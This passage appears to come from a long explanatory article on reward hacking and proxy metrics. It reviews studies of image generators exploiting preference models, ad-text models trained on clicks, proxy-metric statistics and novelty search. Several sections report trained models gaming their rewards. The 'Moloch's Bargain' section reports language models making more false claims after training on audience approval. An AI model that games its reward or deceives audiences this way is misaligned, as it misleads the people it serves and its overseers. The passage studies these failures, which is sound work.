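A common safeguard is to subtract β × KL from the reward, where KL is the generator's divergence from the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β prevents the generator from learning much, while a small one lets it exploit the preference model. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a training method called Flow-GRPO raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it.

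### Different rewards, different faults

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open image model, Janus-Pro, with three rewards in separate runs. HPS predicts preference, Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks whether the things named in the prompt appear, and ORM judges whether the image matches the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

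Training on a single reward mainly improved that reward's score and closely related ones. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects, and aesthetic scores fell.

All four runs also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but HPS still dominated the training and the colours stayed unrealistic. Neither reward measures whether an object has a plausible shape, so combining them did not address the structural faults.

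Hong and colleagues confirmed this with 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The detector scored both images equally in 143 pairs. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the flawed image 0.299 and the clean one 0.280, while the detector gave both the maximum score.

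Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, see a further problem with weighted sums. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a single target for all of them can push the generator towards shortcuts on prompts where it has already reached the highest score it can. Their method sets a target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores the generator has achieved on it. People preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons. Even so, when the researchers checked four scores at once, only 17% of images beat the original model on all four, a trade-off that average scores can hide.

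### Adding a penalty for artefacts

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to cover the missing quality. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers did not train the model, but used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs, counting ties as half.

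The table shows GPT-4o's grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of the four training runs with and without the added reward.

| Training reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

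Realism improved in every run. Aesthetics fell in the two that used HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours.

The untrained model scored only 0.36 for realism, so even the flawed rewards improved its score. The harm was clearer in a larger version of Janus-Pro, which started at 0.55. HPS training lowered its realism score to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the models it is checking.

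### An unwanted person behind the snowball

A preference model can also reward features the prompt never mentioned. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoRubric-T2I* that such models often favour bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. One of their prompts described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps with HPSv3, a newer model in the HPS series, the image generator added a person and still got a high score.

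HPSv3 training lowered a generator's scores on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 61.0% to 58.8% for short prompts and from 64.0% to 62.6% for long ones. It raised scores on TIIF, another test of prompt following, from 65.3% to 68.8% for short prompts and from 62.7% to 64.3% for long ones. Preference training can therefore make a generator worse at following prompts, but it doesn't always.

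Kao and colleagues replaced the single score with a learned rubric. They used a language model to generate written rules explaining people's choices in 256 pairs of images, and a logistic regression to select the 20 most useful rules and weight each one. During training, a vision-language model evaluated each image against all 20 rules. This raised the short-prompt results to 62.7% on UniGenBench++ and 71.6% on TIIF.

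In a test, 30 people chose their favourite of four models' images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points, is roughly what one gets by treating all 600 choices as independent. Because the choices share only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### What people thought of the images

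Mao and colleagues asked 12 experts to compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training. Training on PickScore, which predicts human preference, raised that score, but the experts rated the images' technical quality lower than the original model's. Training with a reward for legible text raised the accuracy of text in images from 58% to 91%, but both quality and aesthetics got worse.

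The researchers tried to prevent this by updating the preference model during training, using reference images as good examples and the generator's own images as bad ones. They updated it whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than the references, which they took as a sign of reward hacking.

The resulting generator had a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary training. But the experts preferred the quality of its images in 70% of comparisons, so PickScore didn't reflect a difference that people could see. Another version replaced PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained to tell the references from the generated images. Its PickScore was only 21.90, yet the experts preferred its quality to that of the 22.82 model in 93.5% of comparisons.

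The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so some of this improvement may come from imitating a better model. However, the experts preferred the DINO version in over 70% of comparisons with a model trained only to reproduce the references.

### Five million votes and a veto

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to combine these ideas. The researchers trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena's image leaderboard, then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator. When the preference model was the only reward, the images became more attractive but increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

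The researchers therefore added a faithfulness score based on yes-or-no questions about what each prompt asked for, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. The generator then began adding objects that made the answers obvious. One prompt asked for toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A third score penalised unrequested additions. Applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background detail, so Ban and colleagues limited it to prompts that a language model classified as strict, about 31% of the total.

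The researchers then examined 205 of the new model's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it produced photorealistic images when the prompt asked for an illustration. For a second model, the researchers wrote detectors for both exploits. A detected exploit cancelled any positive preference score, but avoiding the exploits did not raise the score. This method had a win rate of 63.5% against the original generator, compared with 52.6% when images got points for passing the detectors.

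The table shows how often two model judges preferred each version to the original.

| Rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

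Combining preference with faithfulness made the biggest difference. The penalty for additions added 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.4 with GPT-5.4. The paper's text gives the Gemini gain as 7.1 points, which doesn't match its table. The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, but the model trained with it won more often on faithfulness and clean text. That model and the earlier one had different strengths, which may be why averaging them worked.

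Training the preference model on more votes raised the win rate, but slowly. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. This is consistent with the logarithmic relationship that Aouad and colleagues found.

In blind votes on Arena, the final model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133, a 69-point lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Most of this gain came before the veto and the averaging, which together added 12 points, less than the 13-point margin of error. A second generator, Ideogram 4, gained about 20 points, or a win rate of roughly 53%. Preference-only training had made Ideogram 4 much worse, with a win rate of 26.6% according to Gemini. Training also damaged its ability to write text in images, so the researchers had to add another reward for text.

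Everyone who wrote the paper works at Arena, which supplied the votes, the prompts and the leaderboard. The result is good evidence that the method pleases Arena's voters, but weaker evidence about anyone else. On 791 prompts from another source, Gemini still picked the final model's images 60% of the time. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand.

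### Loss of variety

A generator can produce good images that all look alike, and a model that scores one image at a time cannot detect this. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) separates *semantic collapse*, where images lose recognisable content, from *diversity collapse*, where they become too similar. The paper measures diversity by generating many images, using a vision model to measure the difference between each pair, and averaging the results.

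Some loss of variety follows from the objective itself. If the only aim is a high expected score, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring image every time. A KL penalty reduces this loss. In theory, the best generator under the penalty produces each image with probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a generator draws posters in two styles equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. In a Bradley–Terry preference model, the first style then scores about 0.41 higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained generator would use the first style 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it would use that style 98% of the time, and with no penalty, always. So with a weak penalty, the 40% who prefer the second style would almost never see it, even if the preference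 model were perfectly accurate.

Experiments show similar effects, although real training usually stops before it reaches this theoretical optimum. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several existing methods for training the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS. With two of them, the generator produced nearly identical faces even when the prompts asked for different people, and failed to vary the images' tones on request. These observations come from sample images that the researchers chose to illustrate their own alternative method.

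No published study appears to have found that ordinary preference training leaves variety intact, but the loss can be reduced. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added incentives for variety throughout training. Their method produced 4% to 81% more diversity than other methods at the same level of alignment with the task, and 14% to 56% better alignment at the same level of diversity. Training can therefore produce images that follow the prompt or please people without losing as much variety as ordinary training does.

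### One idea of beauty

Variety can also narrow across many subjects if the scores favour one taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used to evaluate generated images and to select training data for generators such as Stable Diffusion. Across about 330,000 images from two art datasets, the predictor gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. Some narrowing may therefore happen when training data is selected, before preference training begins.

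*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that facial attractiveness distorts preference scores for pictures of people. It warns that generators could reinforce narrow ideals of beauty if they produce mostly attractive faces. It also cites earlier work in which the LAION predictor scored images of women systematically higher than images of men and LGBTQ+ people.

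Biased scores don't prove that generators trained on them become equally biased. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested both the scores and the generators. They asked generators for deliberately ugly, low-quality or negative images, which an artist might want for a critical or unsettling work. Generators trained for aesthetic appeal often produced conventionally beautiful pictures instead. Preference models also gave low scores to "anti-aesthetic" images that matched the prompt exactly, so training on those scores would discourage a generator from following such prompts. The position paper argues against a universal aesthetic standard, but the failure it describes doesn't depend on anyone's view of beauty, because the prompt stated what the user wanted.

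A developer can choose a different taste for a generator. Mao and colleagues used anime and science-fiction pictures as references to move Stable Diffusion 3 towards each style. Each resulting generator still favours a single style, so serving people with different tastes would take several generators or a way for users to supply their own references.

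## What happens when audience response is the objective?

Preference models learn from the votes of people whom a website or researcher asked to choose. Advertising platforms record responses more directly, by logging who saw an advertisement and who clicked on it, so they can make the response itself the objective.

### Training a model on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations of their Facebook ad text. The advertiser can select up to five versions, edit them or ignore the suggestions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a model for this tool to raise the *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click.

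Their data came from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. In each pair of texts, the researchers labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs, because a model that predicted the rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to score highly on the reward model. The objective included a KL penalty, as well as a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts.

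The field experiment ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. The researchers randomly gave each advertiser either the new model, AdLlama, or one that had only learned to imitate curated advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that increase of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

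The experiment compared advertisers rather than individual texts, and those with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from. Every group had an AI tool, so the result doesn't show how either model compares with what advertisers would have written alone.

### What a click leaves out

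Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions, such as purchases. They chose clicks because purchases are much rarer, which makes the conversion rate noisier. Suppose an advertisement gets 100,000 views, 3,000 clicks and 60 purchases. Chance alone would typically change the number of clicks by about 2% and the number of purchases by about 13%, so chance variation in purchases could easily hide a 6.7% improvement.

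The study doesn't report sales figures. If clicks rose by 6.7% but the share of clickers who bought something fell by more than 6.3%, the advertiser would make fewer sales. The researchers didn't measure whether the texts were accurate or whether readers later trusted the advertiser less. The training labels recorded only which text got more clicks, so an appealing false claim could earn the same reward as an appealing true one. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they may have caught some errors. Everyone who wrote the paper works or has worked for Meta, which also chose the measure of success.

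### Forty AI messages against ten human ones

In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain. They trained a small ranking model on one advertiser's past experiments and left the language model that wrote the drafts unchanged. The ranking model ordered the drafts, and the language model used that order to write better ones.

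The researchers then tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million people. People had written ten of the versions, and the other 40 were AI-refined variants. The system split the first batch equally among the versions, then sent more of the ones that recipients opened most often. The best AI-refined version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one.

Some of that lead comes from comparing 40 AI-refined emails with only ten human ones. If both groups had the same normal distribution of quality, the best of 40 would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten about 1.5. The top six emails were all AI-refined, which would happen about 24% of the time even if authorship made no difference. The published rankings imply that at most 20 of the 40 AI-refined emails beat the average human one. The result shows the value of writing and testing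 many versions, which AI makes much easier, but not that AI usually writes better emails. In two further experiments, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%, again with more than three AI-refined versions for each human one.

Predicted response was a poor guide to the winner. The email that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd, and the model had placed the winner 19th. In a separate offline test, the researchers refined texts up to three times and scored them with a second ranking model that had not guided the changes. The average gain was 0.36 after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three. When scored by the model that had guided the changes, the gain after the third round was still 0.28. This is the same kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

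Seven of the eight authors work at Meta. They don't report data on purchases, which they say are noisier and take longer to observe. An email that misleads people about its contents could therefore do well in this test.

### Adding quality and conversions to the reward

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's system for producing video advertisements from product information and an advertiser's existing material. The researchers, all from TikTok's owner ByteDance, collected training data by showing viewers randomly chosen videos from groups of 12 for the same product. This bypassed the usual ranking system, which would have shown some videos more often than others. From each group, they used the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates as a training pair.

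The researchers recognised that a video with visual glitches or clickbait could still attract clicks, so they trained a second reward model on people's judgements of quality. This model agreed with those judgements on 69.5% of test pairs, but with the click results on only 53.3%. Quality, as TikTok's experts define it, is therefore a poor predictor of which video will get more clicks.

The table shows how often videos from each trained version beat those from the version before reward training.

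| Reward during the last stage of training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding the quality reward barely reduced predicted clicks. However, these comparisons were based on the two reward models, so the figures may partly reflect how well the training exploited those models.

In a live test, reward training raised the click-through rate by 2.72% and the share of clicks that led to a conversion by 2.63%. The total value of conversions, which counts each one at the advertiser's bid, rose by 9.61%. The conversion results are better evidence of commercial value than clicks alone, because advertisements that attracted clicks by misleading people would probably turn fewer of those clicks into conversions. Bu and colleagues give no margins of error for these gains and don't report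 what viewers thought of the advertiser afterwards.

Rewarding conversions instead of clicks doesn't remove the need for other checks. *RELATE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, compares versions of an advertising-text model trained with different rewards. A version rewarded only for length and format had a predicted conversion rate of 0.13%. Adding predicted conversions to the reward raised this to 0.45%, but lowered the score for correctness, relevance and compliance from 0.88 to 0.66 and the score for variety from 0.48 to 0.21.

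The final system also rewarded correctness, relevance, compliance and variety, and scored 0.94 for the first three and 0.97 for variety. Its predicted conversion rate was 0.20%, so more than three-quarters of the earlier gain was lost. Much of that gain may have depended on texts that Baidu would not want to publish, or on prediction errors. The final system still raised actual conversions per view by 9.19% compared with an older production model.

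### False claims to simulated customers

None of these live tests measured deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did, though with simulated audiences. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini chose between them 20 times, each time as a different persona.

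The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other method also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading statements in messages about new items. The table gives results for the method that included comments. The win rates compare each trained model with its original version.

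| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed a reported death toll from 78 to 80. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

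The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater and larger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different trained models. The 6.3% is the gap between a 56.3% win rate and 50%, not an increase in the number of products sold. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000.

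The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the product description. They never received the product either, so the seller lost nothing by making a false claim. Real customers can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, and may avoid the seller in future. Some claims that worked in the simulation might therefore hurt a real seller. But returns and lost trust come after the click, so a model trained only on clicks would have much the same incentive to make false claims as in the simulation.

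El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will prefer, but these people didn't buy anything either. They report no such check for the election or social media messages, so the paper is weak evidence about how much training on real audiences would increase false claims.

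### Sensitivity and agreement

A *north star metric* is the long-term outcome that an organisation wants its experiments to improve, such as how long subscribers stay. A single change usually affects this metric slowly and only a little, so product teams judge most experiments by a short-term proxy.

A good proxy has to be *sensitive*, meaning that it shows statistically significant effects often enough to be useful, and its effects have to agree with those on the north star. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) studied both properties in 307 experiments on a recommendation system. Its agreement score is the number of experiments in which the proxy and the north star moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, with the result rescaled.

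| Proxy | Sensitivity | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 |
| Earlier combination of all three | 0.182 | 0.611 |
| New combination of all three | 0.181 | 0.666 |

Metric 2 detects effects about six times as often as Metric 1, but agrees with the north star much less. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) discusses this trade-off and is the source of the earlier combination. Metric 2 and both combinations form a Pareto front, as some of the photograph-labelling programs did. Metric 1 isn't on it, because the earlier combination has the same agreement and is almost three times as sensitive.

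The Pareto front leaves the final choice to the team. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead combine the two properties in one number, the correlation between the proxy's *measured* effect and the north star's *true* effect. They call it proxy quality:

quality = r / √(1 + v/s)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, v is the variance of the proxy's measurement noise, and s is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. A proxy with a small v/s is sensitive because its noise is low relative to its true effects.

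The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that in a small experiment, proxy A has r = 0.9 and v/s = 8, while proxy B has r = 0.5 and v/s = 0.56. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.40, so the team should use B. With 100 times as many users, v is 100 times smaller and the qualities become 0.87 and 0.50, so the team should use A.

### Combining several proxies

A team can often do better by combining proxies than by picking one. Let w be the list of weights on the proxies, and let c be the list of covariances between the true effect on each proxy and the true effect on the north star. Let S be the covariance matrix of the true effects on the proxies, and let V be the covariance matrix of the measurement noise.

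The combined proxy's covariance with the north star is wᵀc. Noise adds nothing to this because it is unrelated to the true effects. The combined proxy's variance is wᵀ(S + V)w, which does include noise. The team therefore maximises

wᵀc / √(wᵀ(S + V)w).

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so the team can fix wᵀc at 1 and minimise the variance. If none of the resulting weights is negative, the solution is

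w ∝ (S + V)⁻¹c,

which the team then rescales so that the weights add up to 1. If some would be negative, a standard optimisation program can find the best weights that are zero or more. Investors solve the same problem when they look for the portfolio with the highest return for its risk. An investor gains little by putting a lot of money into two shares that rise and fall together, and a team gains little by putting a lot of weight on two proxies that do the same.

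Estimating S and c is the difficult part because nobody observes true effects. Raw correlations can make a proxy look better than it is, since the proxy and the outcome it stands for are measured on the same users. For example, if a test group happens to include more enthusiastic users, viewing time and retention may both rise even if the new feature has no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model of past experiments to separate this shared noise from real effects.

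The last row of the table covers experiments that were not used to choose the weights. Agreement rose from 0.611 to 0.666, with almost the same sensitivity as the earlier combination. This is a modest improvement on one company's data. The agreement score also compares the proxy with noisy measurements, because the true effects on the north star are unknown.

### Blending in the north star

Sometimes a team can measure the north star during an experiment, but not precisely. Netflix, for example, can see whether members are still subscribed at the end of a test, though most changes affect retention too little to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, treats the north star as one more metric to weight. The approximate formula is

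w ∝ (S + (1 + z²)V)⁻¹c,

where S, V and c now include the north star. The team launches a change only if the blended result is more than z standard errors above zero. This requirement makes noise more costly, so the formula multiplies V by 1 + z². With the common threshold z = 1.645, the multiplier is about 3.7, and a stricter threshold shifts more weight to precise proxies.

In Chou's example with one proxy, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the north star, with a correlation of 0.8. The noise variance per user is 25 for the proxy and 16 for the north star, and the noise covariance is 8. If the treatment and control groups each have n users, V consists of these three noise figures, each multiplied by 2/n.

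With k = 7.41/n, the formula gives the following weights before rescaling:

- Proxy: 1.2k
- North star: 0.0036 − 0.39k

For n = 10,000, these are 0.00089 and 0.00331, so the north star gets 79% of the weight. The table gives the results for other values of n.

| Users in each group | Weight on the north star | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 27% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 44% |
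| 100,000 | 98% | 80% |

The weights alone are misleading because a typical true effect on the proxy is ten times as large as one on the north star. The last column corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of that metric's true effects. With 10,000 users in each group, the proxy still has most of the influence, even though the north star has most of the weight.

Chou also shows that the better a team's proxy is, the more experiments it should run, with fewer users in each. A team with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger experiments so that it can base more of its decisions on the north star metric itself.

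### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a change improves a proxy that normally rises with the outcome, but makes the outcome worse. Suppose that in a shop's past experiments, advertisements with more clicks also led to more sales. A new advertisement falsely claims that a discount ends tonight. Clicks rise from 30 to 36 per 1,000 views, but the share of people who buy after they click falls from 5% to 4%. Sales therefore fall from 1.50 to 1.44 per 1,000 views.

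Tripuraneni and colleagues give a formula for how often the signs of the two effects match. It assumes that effects follow a normal distribution and average zero across experiments. The probability that the proxy points in the wrong direction is then

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the proxy quality. A quality of zero gives 50%, as expected from guessing. Their new combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, for which the formula gives about 40%. This counts every experiment, including those with tiny effects, so a team that launches only after significant results would make fewer mistakes.

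A larger experiment reduces errors from noise, but it can't correct an imperfect correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the objective. In Chou's example, that correlation is 0.8, so the two effects would have opposite signs in about 20% of experiments even with unlimited users.

These probabilities apply only if new experiments resemble past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the shop's earlier experiments, clicks and sales may have risen together because clearer descriptions attracted people who wanted the product. False urgency raises clicks without making the product suit buyers better, which is an example of causal Goodhart. Testing hundreds more honest advertisements would give a more precise estimate of the old relationship, but wouldn't show the effect of dishonest ones.

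Training on clicks can create this kind of new change because it favours whatever raises clicks. Generated messages may also fall outside the range of past experiments, which Lee and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on their ranking model alone. Agreement between clicks and sales in human-written advertisements is therefore limited evidence that the two will agree in advertisements a model has optimised for clicks. TikTok's live test avoided this problem for conversions by measuring them on the new videos, but it couldn't measure trust that viewers might lose later.

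A team that starts making a new kind of change can measure the north star directly in the first few large experiments and compare the results with what the proxy predicted. It can also keep some users on the old version for several months to look for delayed harm. Chou's blended metric gives some protection against a misleading proxy in large experiments, where the north star has enough influence to offset it. In the example with 1,000 users per group, the north star has only about 1% of the influence, so a harmful change that raised the proxy would probably still look like a success.

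## Can good designs be found without a fixed objective?

Most of the methods described so far keep the designs that score highest. This may misdirect a search even when nobody can exploit the measure, because early versions of a good design can score worse than designs that never lead to a good one.

An objective can steer a search away from the intermediate results that lead to a solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective *deceptive* and the intermediate results *stepping stones*. They compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls. To get free, the person first has to push both fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. A related paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for identifying the steps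 towards it.

### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested this argument in two mazes, using small neural networks to steer a simulated robot. An evolutionary search randomly changed the networks and bred from the ones that scored best. In the objective-based version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to a target point, measured in a straight line. Both mazes had dead ends near the target, so a robot could score well by getting stuck in one.

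In *novelty search*, a network scored well if its robot finished somewhere that earlier robots had not. The score did not depend on the distance to the target, but the software still checked whether a robot had arrived so that it could stop the search. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
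| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and objective-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, following the objective worked no better than selecting parents at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved a more difficult maze in 48 of 100 runs and objective-based search in none.

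The last row of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always reach a new position by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Neither method worked, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Web pages and posters are more like the open maze, because there are endless ways to make a page different without making it useful.

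Novelty search also did better on a task with no walls, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Across 50 runs, the best walkers averaged 4.0 metres with novelty search and 2.9 metres with an objective based on distance. The robot's body and the laws of physics limited what it could do, so after the search had found several ways to fall over, staying upright was one of the few new behaviours left.

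### What counts as new?

The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

novelty(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when the search found them. The archive helps stop the search from returning to places it has already explored.

Suppose an archive has three posters, each with two colours, whose headlines take up 10%, 14% and 60% of the height. A search proposes two more:

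- Poster A has two colours and a 40% headline.
- Poster B has eight colours and a 12% headline.

With k = 2 and ordinary straight-line distance, A's nearest neighbours are 20 and 26 away, so its novelty is 23. B is about 6.3 from each of its nearest neighbours, so A counts as much more novel. If the developer records headline height as a fraction instead of a percentage, A's score falls to 0.23 and B's is about 6.0, so B counts as more novel. A new typeface or a joke in the headline wouldn't change either score, because the distance includes only height and colour.

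The distance measure is therefore also a proxy that someone has to choose. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones. In the maze, they compared robots by where they finished, which worked partly because they knew that location mattered. When they described each robot only by its distance from the target, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots on opposite sides of the maze could then look identical, so the search might ignore a useful new position.

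Novelty search still worked when each description was more detailed, with 200 positions from the robot's route. It also worked with a coarse description that recorded only which of 16 squares the robot finished in, although it then needed about three times as many evaluations.

### The best candidate in each cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method that seeks variety but still uses a score. *MAP-Elites* divides candidates into a grid by traits that a person has chosen, and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each cell. After filling some cells with random candidates, the search repeats these steps:

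1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its candidate.
2. Measure the copy's traits to find its cell, and measure its score.
3. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.

Suppose a café owner wants a web page and chooses two traits, length and number of pictures. The score, out of 100, reflects how easily test visitors find the menu and opening hours. After a while, the grid looks like this:

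| | No pictures | 1–3 pictures | 4 or more pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74 | 81 | 58 |
| Long | 66 | 70 | empty |

The search picks the page that scored 58 and adds a description of each dish. The new page scores only 49, but it fills the empty cell for long pages with many pictures. A later change puts each picture beside the dish it shows, which raises the score to 77. The search then makes another copy and cuts each description to one line. This page is short again and scores 88, so it replaces the original page that scored 58. The best page in the grid now descends from the page that scored 49, which was once the worst and which a search that bred only from its top scorer would have discarded.

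The scores in this example are invented, but Mouret and Clune found that the ancestors of good solutions often came from many parts of the grid. In a test with small neural networks, MAP-Elites found a better top solution than an ordinary evolutionary search did, and it found good solutions in more cells. They described the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to repeat the experiments.

With a grid, a designer can also avoid deciding how much of something to reward. An earlier search for soft-bodied simulated robots rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Adding a reward for bone might have led the search to use too much of it. If the amount of bone is instead a trait on the grid, the designer can see the best robot found at each level and then choose.

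The grid ensures variety only in the chosen traits. All six café pages could have the same colours and tone, and "four pictures" could mean one picture repeated four times. The grid doesn't correct a faulty score either, because a page with a wrongly high score can replace a better one in its cell and then be modified to fill other cells. The same is true of the related archives in program searches such as AlphaEvolve.

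Each extra trait also multiplies the number of cells to fill. Five traits with ten levels each make 100,000 cells, far too many for people to test a page for each by hand. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, even when software does the scoring.

Rewarding variety directly may not be necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits one objective into many, for example by separately counting the reward a robot earns in each quarter of a maze. The search favours parents that do well on different parts. With 16 or 64 parts, this method outperformed MAP-Elites in the maze tests. A person still has to find a useful split, and dividing a maze by location relies on much the same knowledge as comparing robots by where they finish.

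### Breeding pictures by taste

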